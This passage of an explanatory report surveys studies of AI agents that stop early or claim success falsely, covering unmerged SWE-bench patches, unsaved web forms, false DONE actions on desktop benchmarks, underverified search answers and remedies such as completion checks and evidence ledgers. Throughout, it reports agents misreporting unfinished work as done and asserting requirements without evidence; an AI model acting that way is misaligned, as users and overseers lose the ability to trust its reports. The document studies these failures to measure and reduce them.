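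In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The maintainers were not told who or what had written each patch. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the second half of 2025.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a share of the human one:

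*adjusted rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68*

A model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers rejected some patches over style, but they rejected others because the patches broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. They were told to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient. METR also tried counting a patch as acceptable if a maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being merged. The results were very similar, so minor objections to nearly finished patches don't explain the gap.

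It is debatable whether any of these patches amounts to a false claim of success. Submitting a patch implies that it is ready, but the agent may not have said so, and METR graded the code, not the agents' descriptions of it. The implication is fairly strong in the 2025 study because the agent had instructions to test its solution, run any formatting checks and include evidence that the patch solved the problem. An agent that followed these instructions and still submitted a patch without its core function was presenting unfinished work as finished. The instructions didn't mention documentation, so a patch that lacked it is much weaker evidence of a false claim. So are the patches in the 2026 study that maintainers rejected only for their style.

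The agents also had no chance to respond to the reviewers, though human programmers usually do. The 47 human patches had already been accepted by their projects, so the comparison is between first drafts and finished work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce patches that maintainers would merge. A round of feedback might have fixed many of them, but the first submissions would still have been incomplete. The 50% is best understood as the share of apparently finished patches that still needed work, and newer models may well do better.

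### Making placeholders visible

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to leave placeholders. *Generative UI* (2026), which has a model build small interactive pages, instructs it not to use placeholder controls, mock functions or dummy text. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tells the agent that passing the available checks doesn't prove the work is complete, and asks it to identify anything unfinished. These instructions aren't evidence that the agents comply. When GPT-5.5 was warned not to treat the tests as the goal in Ma and colleagues' experiment, it still bypassed the library in both of the runs in which it used the tests.

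A harness can instead make unfinished code fail in an obvious way. *AECP* (2026) does this for teams of coding agents. When one agent promises a function to the others, the harness creates a stub that raises an error when called. When the agent says the work is complete, a program checks that no stubs remain and that each function accepts and returns the promised kinds of data.

This check would catch the shop's download function if the agent had left the harness's stub in place. It would miss the postage function, which returns a number, 4.99, as it should. The program checks the code without running it, so it can't detect that the postage is the same for every parcel.

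*A-JIT* (2026) relies on Bosque, a programming language with a special symbol for unwritten code. The symbol can include details such as the expected inputs and results, which another agent can use to write the code later. Placeholders marked this way are easy to find, but an agent can still write a fixed value instead of using the symbol.

Ma and colleagues' method of replacing code with something that does nothing can help catch what these checks miss. If the shop's developer disables the code for cancelling orders and every test still passes, either the tests don't cover cancellation or the page never used that code.

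## Web and computer-use agents that stop before the last step

Web and computer-use agents work with the same screens as people. They look at a web page or a screenshot of the desktop, then click, type or scroll. On many of those screens, nothing takes effect until the user presses a final button such as Save, Submit or Send. An agent that skips this step can stop at a screen that looks finished.

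Suppose a shop employee asks an agent to change Maria Lopez's phone number in the customer system to 555-0142.

| Agent's action | Screen afterwards | Number in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for "Lopez" | One matching customer | 555-0199 |
| Opens her record | A form showing 555-0199 | 555-0199 |
| Types the new number | The form showing 555-0142 | 555-0199 |
| Ends the run and writes, "Maria Lopez's number is now 555-0142" | The same form | 555-0199 |

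Until someone presses Save, the customer's new phone number exists only in the browser, and it is lost if the employee closes the tab. The form usually shows the same customer and number before and after saving, perhaps with a brief confirmation afterwards, so an agent that checks its work by looking for 555-0142 on the screen will find it either way.

An outcome check reads the number from the database, so the contents of the form don't affect it. The agent could make nearly the same check by leaving the record and reopening it.

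Real agents miss the same kind of step. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people a desktop agent running on GPT-5 to use for three weeks. Given one command to export a Word document as a PDF, the agent found the export option and selected PDF but never clicked the Save button that would have created the file. A sighted user might notice the open window at a glance, but a blind user would have to find it with a screen reader.

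GPT-5 partly completed 431 of the participants' 1,258 commands, and the researchers recorded "termination failures" in 76 of these. The category includes both agents that stopped too early and agents that didn't stop when they should have, so 76 out of 431 isn't the rate of premature stops. For example, one agent created a new Excel sheet as requested and then kept creating more.

### The WebArena-Lite audit

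*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of how often web agents stop early, from a human review of failed runs. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on websites modelled on real ones, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map. GPT 5.5 attempted every task once in each of four setups. In the most successful setup, it could take up to 25 actions per task, kept notes on its progress, and had written guidance for most of the tasks. It completed 63 tasks and failed 102.

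For each failure, reviewers looked for the first error that seriously reduced the agent's chance of success.

| First serious error | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Scrolled up and down without finding anything new | 32 |
| Ran out of actions before reaching the necessary page or state | 13 |
| Answered before it had the evidence or had confirmed an action | 13 |
| Requested an action that the browser could not carry out | 9 |
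| Left out a required input, save, submission or confirmation | 8 |
| Repeated exactly the same action | 7 |
| Chose a wrong value or item | 6 |
| Other errors | 14 |

Premature answers and incomplete forms, the two groups that resemble the phone number example, together account for 21 of the 102 failures (21%). The 13 runs labeled "exploration unfinished" in the second row ended because the harness cut them off, not because the agent gave up.

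Reviewers labelled the point where a run first went wrong, which may be long before it ended, so the 21 runs aren't a count of false success claims. If an agent edits the wrong customer's record, saves it and reports success, the run counts as a wrong choice of item. The premature answers also include replies to questions that the agent hadn't researched enough, a problem that search agents share.

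One of the failed tasks closely matches the phone number example. The agent had to produce a February sales report in the shop's administration pages. It entered the right dates, then stopped without running the report. GPT 5.5 had completed this task without the written guidance, and Gan and colleagues note that guidance can do harm when it leaves out the final confirmation. Each setup was tried only once, though, so the difference could also be due to chance.

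After each action, the agent compared the result with what it had intended and updated an estimate of its progress, but these notes didn't prevent this kind of error. The agent recorded 100% progress in 7 of the 102 failed runs and at least 80% in 18. Some of these runs had an unsaved form, a missing click or no final answer. An agent that believes it has finished has no reason to look for a remaining step, such as saving a form. The notes were for the agent's own use, however, so they don't show what it would have told a user.

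Gan and colleagues contrast those seven runs with 40 failures in which the agent used up its actions. None of the 40 had met all of its task's requirements, and at their best point they had met 56% of them on average. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the seven runs may not be among the 40.

### Successful work that counts as failure

Some agents reach the goal but fail to stop properly. In another WebArena-Lite task, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. By the fourth step it had the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes. It then tried to submit it in formats the harness did not accept, and the run ended with an error.

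Gan and colleagues use one category for runs that reach the required state and then carry on, spoil the result or fail to end validly. At most one of the 102 failures had this as its main label. The problem may be somewhat more common, since a run like the Bridgeport one could also count as an invalid action.

The benchmark's automatic evaluator added errors of its own. Reviewers went through every GPT 5.5 run that the evaluator had failed and found that 47 had in fact succeeded. The evaluator had failed 468 runs across the four setups, so the share of wrong rejections was

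*47 / 468 = 10%*

In some of these runs, the agent had given the right answer in an unexpected format. In others, it had made the requested change, but the evaluator's rule missed it. A researcher who relied on the evaluator would have treated some true reports of success as false. The reviewers didn't re-examine runs that the evaluator had passed, so they could only correct runs it had wrongly failed.

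### Short runs and runs that hit the limit

A simpler way to look for premature stops would be to count the failed runs that ended before the step limit. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 websites, with a limit of 50 steps. The figures cover a basic browser agent, GenericAgent, with eight models, and five combinations of a model and a coding agent. The coding agents, which included Claude Code and Codex, had tools for operating a browser.

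| | GenericAgent | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Failed runs | 1,683 | 633 |
| Failed runs that reached the limit | 878 (52.2%) | 92 (14.5%) |
| Failed runs that ended earlier | 805 (47.8%) | 541 (85.5%) |

The 52.2% is approximate. The success rates that Kerboua and colleagues report for GenericAgent imply about 1,900 failed runs, which would make the share 46%. The coding agents' figures show no such discrepancy.

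Counting the last row as premature stops would greatly exaggerate their number. Kerboua and colleagues warn that run length can't identify premature stops. A short run may be a quick lookup that succeeded, or a run that went wrong early. Some of the coding agents' short runs ended with a request for clarification or a refusal. In one failed run, Codex had to create six files in an online drive, and its final answer honestly reported that one was still missing from the folder.

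An agent can also wrongly stop early without claiming success. Claude Code had to publish a page called "my summer vacation" but concluded that the page did not exist. The other coding agents found and published it.

An agent running on Qwen 3.6 27B created a playlist in a music app, added one of the required songs and ended the run after seven actions, although another required song was missing. Two Gemma models opened a sales record that showed the closing date and status they had to report, then ended the run without giving the user either one.

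One run looks just like the phone number example except for how it ended. Kimi 3.1 Pro collected order and contact details from two systems and filled in a sales order in a third. The last screenshot shows the order marked "Not Saved" because the harness ended the run at the fiftieth step, before the agent could save. An outcome check would find no order whether the agent or the harness had ended the run, so only the trajectory shows which was responsible.

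A higher step limit would help some agents much more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenCode harness reached the limit in 32% of its failed runs, compared with 3.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code failed 113 tasks, so a lack of steps could explain only about four of its failures.

### False DONE actions on the desktop

Desktop benchmarks provide more direct evidence of false claims, because the agent must choose an action called DONE to declare a task complete. OSWorld, the most widely used of them, tests agents on tasks such as editing slides, changing browser settings and converting videos. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) counted false DONE actions across a set of 361 OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 100 actions per task.

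Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 105 of the tasks with a false DONE, and Gemini 3 Flash ended 102 that way. These figures are for agents without the completion check that Han and colleagues were testing. For Sonnet 4.6, the three rates are

*P(claim | failure) = 105 / 110 = 95.5%*

*P(failure | claim) = 105 / (105 + 251) = 29.5%*

*P(false claim) = 105 / 361 = 29.1%*

The second rate assumes that all 251 successful runs ended with DONE. The true rate is probably a little higher, because OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, where the correct ending is to report that the task can't be done.

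When Sonnet 4.6 failed, it almost always declared success, whereas on tau2-bench 36% of failures came with a success claim. Differences between the benchmarks could explain much of this gap. A customer-service agent can hand a difficult case to a person, but a desktop agent can't. Advani also counted claims by their wording, while Han and colleagues counted an action, and an agent could choose DONE even after writing that part of the work was missing.

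An agent that falsely reports DONE may have made another mistake, such as saving a chart with the wrong column, rather than forgotten a last step. The counts measure how often these agents declared failed work complete, but not how often only the last step was missing.

OpenCUA-7B, which is small enough to run on a company's own hardware, falsely declared success far more often. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested it on the same number of OSWorld tasks. With a limit of 100 steps, it falsely declared success on an average of 241 tasks (67%). It succeeded on 26%, no better than the 27% it achieved with 50 steps. Another small model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, falsely declared success on only about 97 tasks (27%) with a limit of 50 steps, and was more prone to getting stuck in a loop.

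Lee and Choi found that fewer runs ran out of steps when the agent had a higher step limit and a longer visible history, but many of the runs that no longer ran out ended in a false DONE instead of a success. A tight step limit can therefore make an agent's reports look more accurate than they would be with more steps, because the harness stops some runs before the agent can make a false claim. Some of the many GenericAgent runs that reached the limit on WebArena-Pro might also have ended in false claims if they had continued.

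### Loud and subtle failures

An agent may be more likely to admit a failure it can plainly see. A developer working alone examined this in a small experiment with browser agents on practice websites. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, attempted each of four short tasks 20 times. The tasks included logging in and deleting items until one remained. A program checked the final page against a success condition the agents had not seen.

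Of the 160 runs, 91 ended in a false success claim and none in an honest failure report. Both models always completed the login task, so all the false claims came from the other three tasks. The models also failed on different tasks. On the deletion task, for example, Mistral Small made 12 false claims and gpt-oss-120b made two.

The developer then interrupted the login task by deleting the cookies that kept the agent logged in and reloading the page, which brought back the login form. Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs.

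Agents may be honest about obvious failures and dishonest about subtle ones, but other differences between the tasks could also explain the results. The honest reports came from the interrupted login task, and the false claims came from different tasks. A better test would produce an obvious failure and a subtle one in the same task.

A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, failed the login task by continuing after it had succeeded. In 34 of 89 runs, it logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as proof of success, and then clicked the link. It then reported success even though it was no longer logged in.

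When the developer placed three other links above "Logout", the failures did not recur in 26 runs. The model seems to have favoured whichever link came first on the page, so the change probably didn't teach the agent when to stop. The failure rate also varied between sessions, from 10% to 60%. The provider has since withdrawn the model, so nobody can repeat this part of the experiment with the same service.

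### Checking the screen before stopping

Han and colleagues tried to prevent false DONE actions with a two-stage check. First, the agent turns the user's request into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen. It compares the screen with this list as it works, and can propose to stop only when every condition holds and the screen has stopped changing. A second call to the same model then reviews the proposal using the original request, the current screen and the recent actions. This review must find visible evidence for every condition, including confirmation that the agent has saved, exported or sent whatever the task requires. If the proposal is rejected, the agent receives feedback on what is missing.

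In one run, the user wanted the slide numbers in a presentation to be red:

1. The agent changed the colour in one of the presentation's templates and declared the task complete. The check rejected this because the number on the slide was still grey and the file was unsaved.
2. The agent searched for instructions and learned that a presentation can have several templates. It changed the second one and declared the task complete again.
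3. The check accepted the colour but rejected the claim, because the file was still unsaved.
4. The agent pressed Ctrl+S, and the check let it stop.

Without the check, this run would have ended at the first step. At the third step, the slide looked exactly as the user wanted, and the agent only had to save its work for the result to be correct.

The overall effect was much smaller than this example suggests.

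| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6: false DONE actions, 100-step limit | 105 | 91 |
| Sonnet 4.6: success rate, 100-step limit | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: false DONE actions, 100-step limit | 102 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: success rate, 100-step limit | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: success rate, 50-step limit | 66.0% | 63.1% |

Even with the check, 92% of Sonnet 4.6's failures and 86% of Gemini 3 Flash's ended in a false DONE. One likely reason is that the same model does the work and judges it, so it can make the same mistake twice. Han and colleagues also point out that a screen can look right while a file has the wrong contents or the computer hasn't finished writing it.

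On a set of 60 tasks, the check also raised the average number of actions from 17 to 27 and the recorded cost per task from at least $0.14 to at least $0.72. The extra actions may be why Gemini 3 Flash did worse with a limit of 50 actions.

The results were better on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks, where the check raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 51.3% to 60.4% with a 50-step limit. Most of the gain came from office documents, where the agent completed 14 of 43 tasks instead of 5. Those tasks often require a saved file, so fewer missing saves could explain part of the gain, but Han and colleagues did not count missing saves separately.

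Other work also suggests that an imperfect check can be useful. *Are We Done Yet?*, a 2025 paper on agents for Apple computers, describes a judge that decides from the screen whether a task is complete. The judge was right at most 73% of the time, yet using it raised the agents' success rates by an average of 27% in relative terms. A gain of that size would raise a 40% success rate to about 51%.

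A judge's accuracy depends on what it sees. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, compared several kinds of judge with human reviewers on 300 tasks from live websites. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results were:

- A judge that saw only the last screenshot agreed with the reviewers 79% of the time.
- A judge that saw every screenshot and the agent's final answer agreed 74% of the time.
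- A judge that selected the most relevant screenshots and ignored the final answer agreed 84% of the time.

Xue and colleagues found that false statements in the agents' final answers often misled the second judge, much as confident closing messages appeared to sway Advani's judges. The first judge's weakness also matters for unsaved changes, because the last screenshot may show a correct form without showing whether the agent pressed Save. An earlier screenshot might show that.

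Small models also often can't act on a rejection. When Lee and Choi added a written check similar to the one in VLAA-GUI, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B declared the task complete again after 73% of rejections, and its success rate fell from 35.3% to 34.2%.

When the agent proposes DONE, Lee and Choi's own method has the model choose its next action four more times from the same screen, without asking it to explain what is missing. The agent may stop only if every valid choice is DONE. Otherwise, the harness carries out one of the other choices. In one case, this kept an agent going when it had written an email but hadn't sent it.

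For OpenCUA-7B, this rule reduced false successes from 241 to 172 and raised the success rate from 26.1% to 30.6%, or about 16 more tasks. But the number of runs that reached the step limit rose from 19 to 65, as many runs that would have stopped too early continued without finishing. That may still be an improvement for the user, since a run that hits the limit doesn't end with a false report.

A majority vote reduced false successes only to 232. Even the unanimous rule accepted the DONE in 101 of 137 cases where Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B eventually failed the task. Asking a model five times won't reveal a mistake if it misreads the screen the same way each time.

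The alternative is to check the work itself. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task in which the agent had to enter the host cities of three conferences for each of seven years. When the agent declared the task complete, the harness checked all 21 cells, found only eight filled in, and made the agent fill in the rest. *StructAgent* can also read information from files and apps that a screenshot doesn't show. A check of that kind would look up Maria Lopez's stored number and find that it was still 555-0199.

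## Search agents that answer before every requirement is met

An agent filling in 21 empty spreadsheet cells can miss any of them. Many research questions similarly have several requirements, and the answer must meet all of them. For example, a user may want a conference venue with 200 seats, step-free access and a free date in May. If the agent checks only the seats and the date, then recommends a venue with steps at the entrance, its answer is wrong even though the venue meets the other two requirements.

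### How small error rates add up

If a task has 12 requirements and the agent meets each one with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the chance that it meets all of them is

*0.97¹² = 0.69*

An agent that gets only 3% of individual requirements wrong would therefore fail 31% of such tasks. If it declared every task complete, 31% of its claims would be false. With 30 requirements per task, 60% of its claims would be false.

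The multiplication depends on independence, which is often unrealistic. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold however the errors are related:

*1 − 12 × 0.03 ≤ P(all 12 met) ≤ 0.97*

The lower limit, 0.64, applies if each error causes a different task to fail. The upper limit applies if the errors always occur together, as when an agent opens the wrong customer's record and gets all 12 fields wrong. For two requirements, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that multiplying their individual success rates gives too low an estimate of meeting both whenever meeting one makes meeting the other more likely.

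Results from WebArena, the larger benchmark from which WebArena-Lite comes, suggest that errors do cluster. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) tested two GPT-4o-mini agents on 96 tasks that require several elements in the answer, such as naming every state that borders Connecticut. The agent that chose its actions step by step gave 22% of the required elements on average, and the one that planned everything in advance gave 12%. Many runs produced no answer, often because the harness had halted them. If the averages count those runs as zero, the answers that the agents did give contained about 38% and 24% of the elements on average.

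Shahnovsky and Dror conclude that the outputs usually contained only a small part of what the task required. Their own figures point to something else. The step-by-step agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.39. If every score had been either 0 or 1, the standard deviation would have been

*√(0.22 × 0.78) = 0.41*

That is the highest value possible with an average of 0.22, so most scores must have been close to 0 or 1. If each partial answer had contained half the elements, there would have been only about eight partial answers in 96 tasks. This agent mostly found all the elements or none, as one would expect when they are all on the same page.

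Dependence between steps can also make things worse, because an early mistake can make later mistakes more likely. In *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026), agents process stacks of similar items, such as receipts for an expense report. An amount in the wrong field can displace the next entry, and it makes the final total wrong. An agent that handles 97% of single receipts correctly may therefore do worse on the twelfth receipt in a stack.

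In practice, agents can complete a much larger share of subtasks than of whole tasks. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) tests agents on healthcare paperwork. In one setup, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of the subtasks but only 51.9% of the whole tasks. The same subtask success rate would produce about the same gap if each task had six subtasks that succeeded or failed independently.

### A ledger of evidence and belief

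A search agent can also miss a requirement by never checking it. Ko, Kim and colleagues studied this in *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (2026), using 215 questions that each place at least three separate requirements on the answer. Nearly half of the questions came from BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, and the rest came from four other existing benchmarks.

An evaluator model, gpt-oss-120b, goes through each trajectory step by step and keeps a ledger. For every candidate answer and every requirement, it records two things:

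- **Evidence:** whether the search results satisfy the requirement, refute it, or leave it open.
- **Belief:** whether the agent's reasoning affirms the requirement, denies it, or doesn't address it.

An answer is "underverified" if the evidence at the end of the run doesn't satisfy every requirement. It can still be correct, because the agent may have known it from training, so it isn't necessarily a false success claim. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which leading search agents mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had.

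One of the questions asks which rabbi, as of 3 August 2024, had worked for both Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia and Beth Israel in West Hartford, Connecticut. An agent's first searches showed that Stephen Fuchs had led Beth Israel from 1997 to 2011. The agent then searched for his name together with Keneseth Israel, several times and in almost the same words. It found a mention of a wedding at which he had officiated, next to the congregation's name, and answered "Rabbi Stephen Lewis Fuchs". This is the ledger for that answer:

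| Requirement | Evidence recorded | Evidence satisfies it? | Agent's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a rabbi | Search results call him one | Yes | Affirmed |
| Worked for Keneseth Israel | Officiated at a wedding | Yes | Affirmed |
| Worked for Beth Israel | Senior rabbi until 2011 | Yes | Affirmed |
| Held both positions by 3 August 2024 | Took a post in Florida in summer 2024 | No | Not addressed |

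The correct answer is Abraham Feldman, who served Keneseth Israel from 1920 to 1925 and Beth Israel from 1925 to 1968. The agent's answer is correctly marked as underverified in the ledger, but for the wrong reason. The gap is in the second row, because conducting a wedding isn't the same as working for a congregation. The Florida post in the last row has no bearing on where Fuchs had worked before. If the question had not included a date, the wrong answer would have passed the ledger's checks.

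Ko and colleagues had people check the ledger's verdicts on 30 answers, and the verdicts were 93% accurate. But all 30 answers came from runs with fewer than six tool calls. One of the main agents averaged 44 turns per question, which leaves more room for mistakes like the one about the wedding.

### Four ways to miss a requirement

Underverified answers were common with every agent, ranging from 52% for Tongyi DeepResearch to 95% for ASearcher. Tongyi DeepResearch was also the most accurate agent, answering 57% of the questions correctly, but a third of its correct answers lacked evidence for at least one requirement. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Ko and colleagues mostly tested agents that run on small or mid-sized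 open models, so their figures don't describe the best agents of late 2026.

The ledger separates four patterns, and one run can contain several of them:

- **Bare assertion:** the agent affirms a requirement without any evidence for it.
- **Overlooked refutation:** the search results contradict a requirement, but the agent doesn't reject the candidate on that point.
- **Stagnation:** evidence and belief stay the same over the last three steps while a requirement is still open.
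- **Premature exit:** the agent answers without ever having addressed one of the requirements.

Premature exit and stagnation were the most frequent failures. One agent ran gpt-oss-120b with ReAct, a simple method in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching. Premature exit occurred on 60% of its questions, stagnation on 56% and overlooked refutation on 10%. A rule that forces the agent to keep searching might help with premature exits, but probably not with stagnation, because a stagnating agent is already searching in the wrong place.

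Tongyi DeepResearch, which was trained intensively for web research, had fewer premature exits than a ReAct agent using the smaller gpt-oss-20b (33% against 55%). But it made bare assertions on 20% of the questions, compared with 7% for the ReAct agent. Ko and colleagues suggest that the trained agent addresses more of the requirements but still accepts some without evidence. The two agents use different models, so training may not be the only cause. A larger model had a similar effect on another agent, Search-o1. Its premature exits fell from 61% to 47%, while its bare assertions rose from 20% to 27%.

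### Counts and comparisons

With some questions, it is especially hard to notice that part of the answer is missing. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates web tasks from pairs of pages so that the answer needs information from both. One task asks for the combined price of two models of football boots and which model customers rate more highly. The agent has to find two prices ($110 and $130) and two ratings (4.5 and 4.7).

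Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 failed tasks. In 90% of them, the agent had not reached every page it needed, and in 40%, some of which were the same tasks, it had stopped early and answered from partial evidence. Early stopping was especially common in tasks that required adding up numbers or comparing things. A missing item is harder to notice in a total than in a list, where a user who asked for five reviews can see that there are only four. In a comparison, the agent can name the right product even if it checked only one.

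The agents ran on GPT-4o, so the 40% is not an estimate for current models. Some answers counted as failures may have been correct, because human checkers confirmed only 87% of the answer keys in a sample of the tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, did something similar in *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents on sites designed to steer them towards worse products. In the hardest tasks, the best product was far down the search results. The model failed 50 times, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages and buying a product that met the user's firm requirements but wasn't the best available. Agents often said they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so the statement was little help in telling which runs had succeeded.

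### What happens as the list grows

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built business tasks of five sizes by adding activities and connecting them to earlier ones. They measured size by the amount of text that passed through the tools in a working solution, which ranged from about 64,000 to 1 million tokens. Five models attempted 210 tasks of each size.

| | Smallest tasks | Largest tasks |
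|---|---|---|
| Goals completed, average of five models | 90.4% | 46.8% |
| Goals completed by Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% |
| Goals completed by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% |
| Failed final answers with under a quarter of the goals met and over half the tool calls unused | 2.4% | 54.0% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of premature stops. More than half of the failed answers on the largest tasks came from agents that had done little of the work and could have continued. This count includes answers in which the agent admitted that work was missing. Larger tasks also produce longer trajectories, so a fuller context window may have contributed to the stops along with the number of goals.

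Experiments with written instructions make it easier to see which requirements models drop. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several, including IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which models had to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, and most errors were omissions when many words were required.

The position of the dropped items changes with the length of the list:

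- With ten instructions, *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's position and whether models followed it.
- With 3 to 20 required words, the pattern depended on the model. GPT-4 included the early words more often, while LLaMA3-8b favoured the late ones.
- With 150 to 200 instructions, models in IFScale violated late instructions noticeably more often than early ones.
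- At the highest densities in IFScale, the errors were spread evenly over the list.

A requirement's position in a task can also affect whether it is met. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave models formatting instructions along with another task, and the models most often missed the instructions that had to be carried out at the end of the answer. An agent that fills in a form but never presses Save also misses the last requirement, though the cause may be different.

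Most of these experiments concern a single piece of writing, without tools. An agent can also drop work for other reasons, such as the tone of the request. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that when requests for office tasks were reworded more formally, the share of tasks in which the agent made no tool calls rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. Agents left out more required actions but did not take more unwanted ones.

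### Whether the final report admits the gap

An agent that stops early can still be honest about what is missing. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested this with 47 simulated cases based on the work of patient advocates, who help people get care. In one case, the agent must find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. A typical case has six required outcomes.

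Fourteen models worked through every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs, and 1,053 of these did not reach all the outcomes. In 744 of the failed runs (71%), the agent chose to finish while required work was still unfinished, and in only 219 did it reach the limit on actions. Nearly all of the agents that finished early had started the work.

Reviewers then read the closing summaries without knowing how the runs had gone. They found 717 clear claims of completion, of which 233 (32%) were false. The share of claims that were true ranged from 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 88% for Claude Opus 5. The false claims account for only about 22% of the incomplete runs, so in most of those runs the agent did not clearly claim to have finished. About a third of all summaries reported both finished and unfinished work. The line between these mixed summaries and clear claims is uncertain, since the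 first two reviewers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.48).

Some of the false claims may be honest mistakes, because the agents received a description of the case but no list of required outcomes. When Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a route known to work, the share of runs that reached every outcome and followed the rules rose from 30% to 91% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could evidently do the work once they knew what it involved.

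### Checklists tied to evidence

Ko and colleagues compared two ways of using a checklist to prevent premature answers. In the first, the harness holds back the ReAct agent's answer and adds a line reminding it to check whether it has verified every requirement. This happens up to three times per question. The second, LiveLedger, is a running version of the evidence ledger. After each search, a model records which requirements the results support for each candidate, and the agent sees this record before its next step. The table shows the results with gpt-oss-120b.

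| | No aid | Reminder | LiveLedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 39.1% | 41.3% | 50.7% |
| Underverified answers | 76.3% | 52.9% | 49.8% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported | 17% | 32% | 32% |
| Average number of turns | 43.8 | 70.5 | 41.6 |

LiveLedger produced about nine percentage points more correct answers than the reminder, but no more correct answers in which every requirement was supported. It may therefore have helped mainly by getting the agent to consider other candidates. With LiveLedger, the agent considered almost three times as many different candidates per turn as with the reminder. LiveLedger also uses more computation than its number of turns suggests, because every ledger update adds some.

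The fall in underverified answers is also less certain than the rise in accuracy, because the same model, gpt-oss-120b, updated the agent's ledger and later judged the evidence. It could have made the same mistake both times. GPT-5 judged accuracy separately. LiveLedger hardly changed either figure for Tongyi DeepResearch.

Changes in the four patterns, in percentage points, show where a checklist can go wrong:

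| | Tongyi DeepResearch | ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | ReAct, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | −2.3 | −10.7 | −27.0 |
| Stagnation | −7.9 | +7.4 | −14.9 |
| Overlooked refutation | +0.9 | +0.9 | −3.3 |
| Bare assertion | +7.9 | +5.6 | +0.9 |

Premature exits became rarer for all three agents, but bare assertions became more common. A list gets the agent to address every item, but the agent can do that by simply declaring an item satisfied. Each item therefore needs its own evidence, such as a quoted passage or a tool result. When an agent with LiveLedger answered the question about the rabbi, its entries for Feldman's two posts were "1920-1925" and "1925-1968", dates that a user can check. The agent had already found Feldman when those entries appeared, so the example doesn't show that the ledger led to the right answer.

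Plain reminders also have limits. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, a more prominent reminder restored compliance with single formatting instructions to 90–100%, but it became unreliable when several instructions applied at once, which is when a user most needs it.

An agent that writes its own checklist can leave a requirement off, and a second model may not notice. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked a model to review lists with either a wrong item or a missing one. The model could see all 15 candidate words and a clear rule for which ones belonged. In one run, its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.28 for wrong items and 0.04 for missing ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness with clinical notes. A judge told to report omissions still scored 0.56 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.89 for content that was present.

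A model also can't be relied on to check off the items on a checklist. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which models received ten instructions at once. A judge model judged that 66% of the answers followed all ten, but a program counted only 21%.

It is safer to take the items directly from the user's request and, where possible, have a program check them, as *StructAgent* did with its 21 cells. The harness can also keep the list where the agent can't edit it. For research questions, a program could at least confirm that each quoted passage appears in the search results. That would catch an invented quotation but not the problem with the note about the wedding, because that passage is real. Somebody still has to read it to notice that it doesn't mention a job.

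## Wrapping up early as the context window fills

Some agents wrap up or give up early because the model treats its context window as nearly full, often when it isn't. Engineers call this context anxiety, though the term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

An agent that stops early because its context window is filling may still admit that work remains. The studies of context anxiety mostly record that the agent stopped, and rarely what it told the user afterwards.

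### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin

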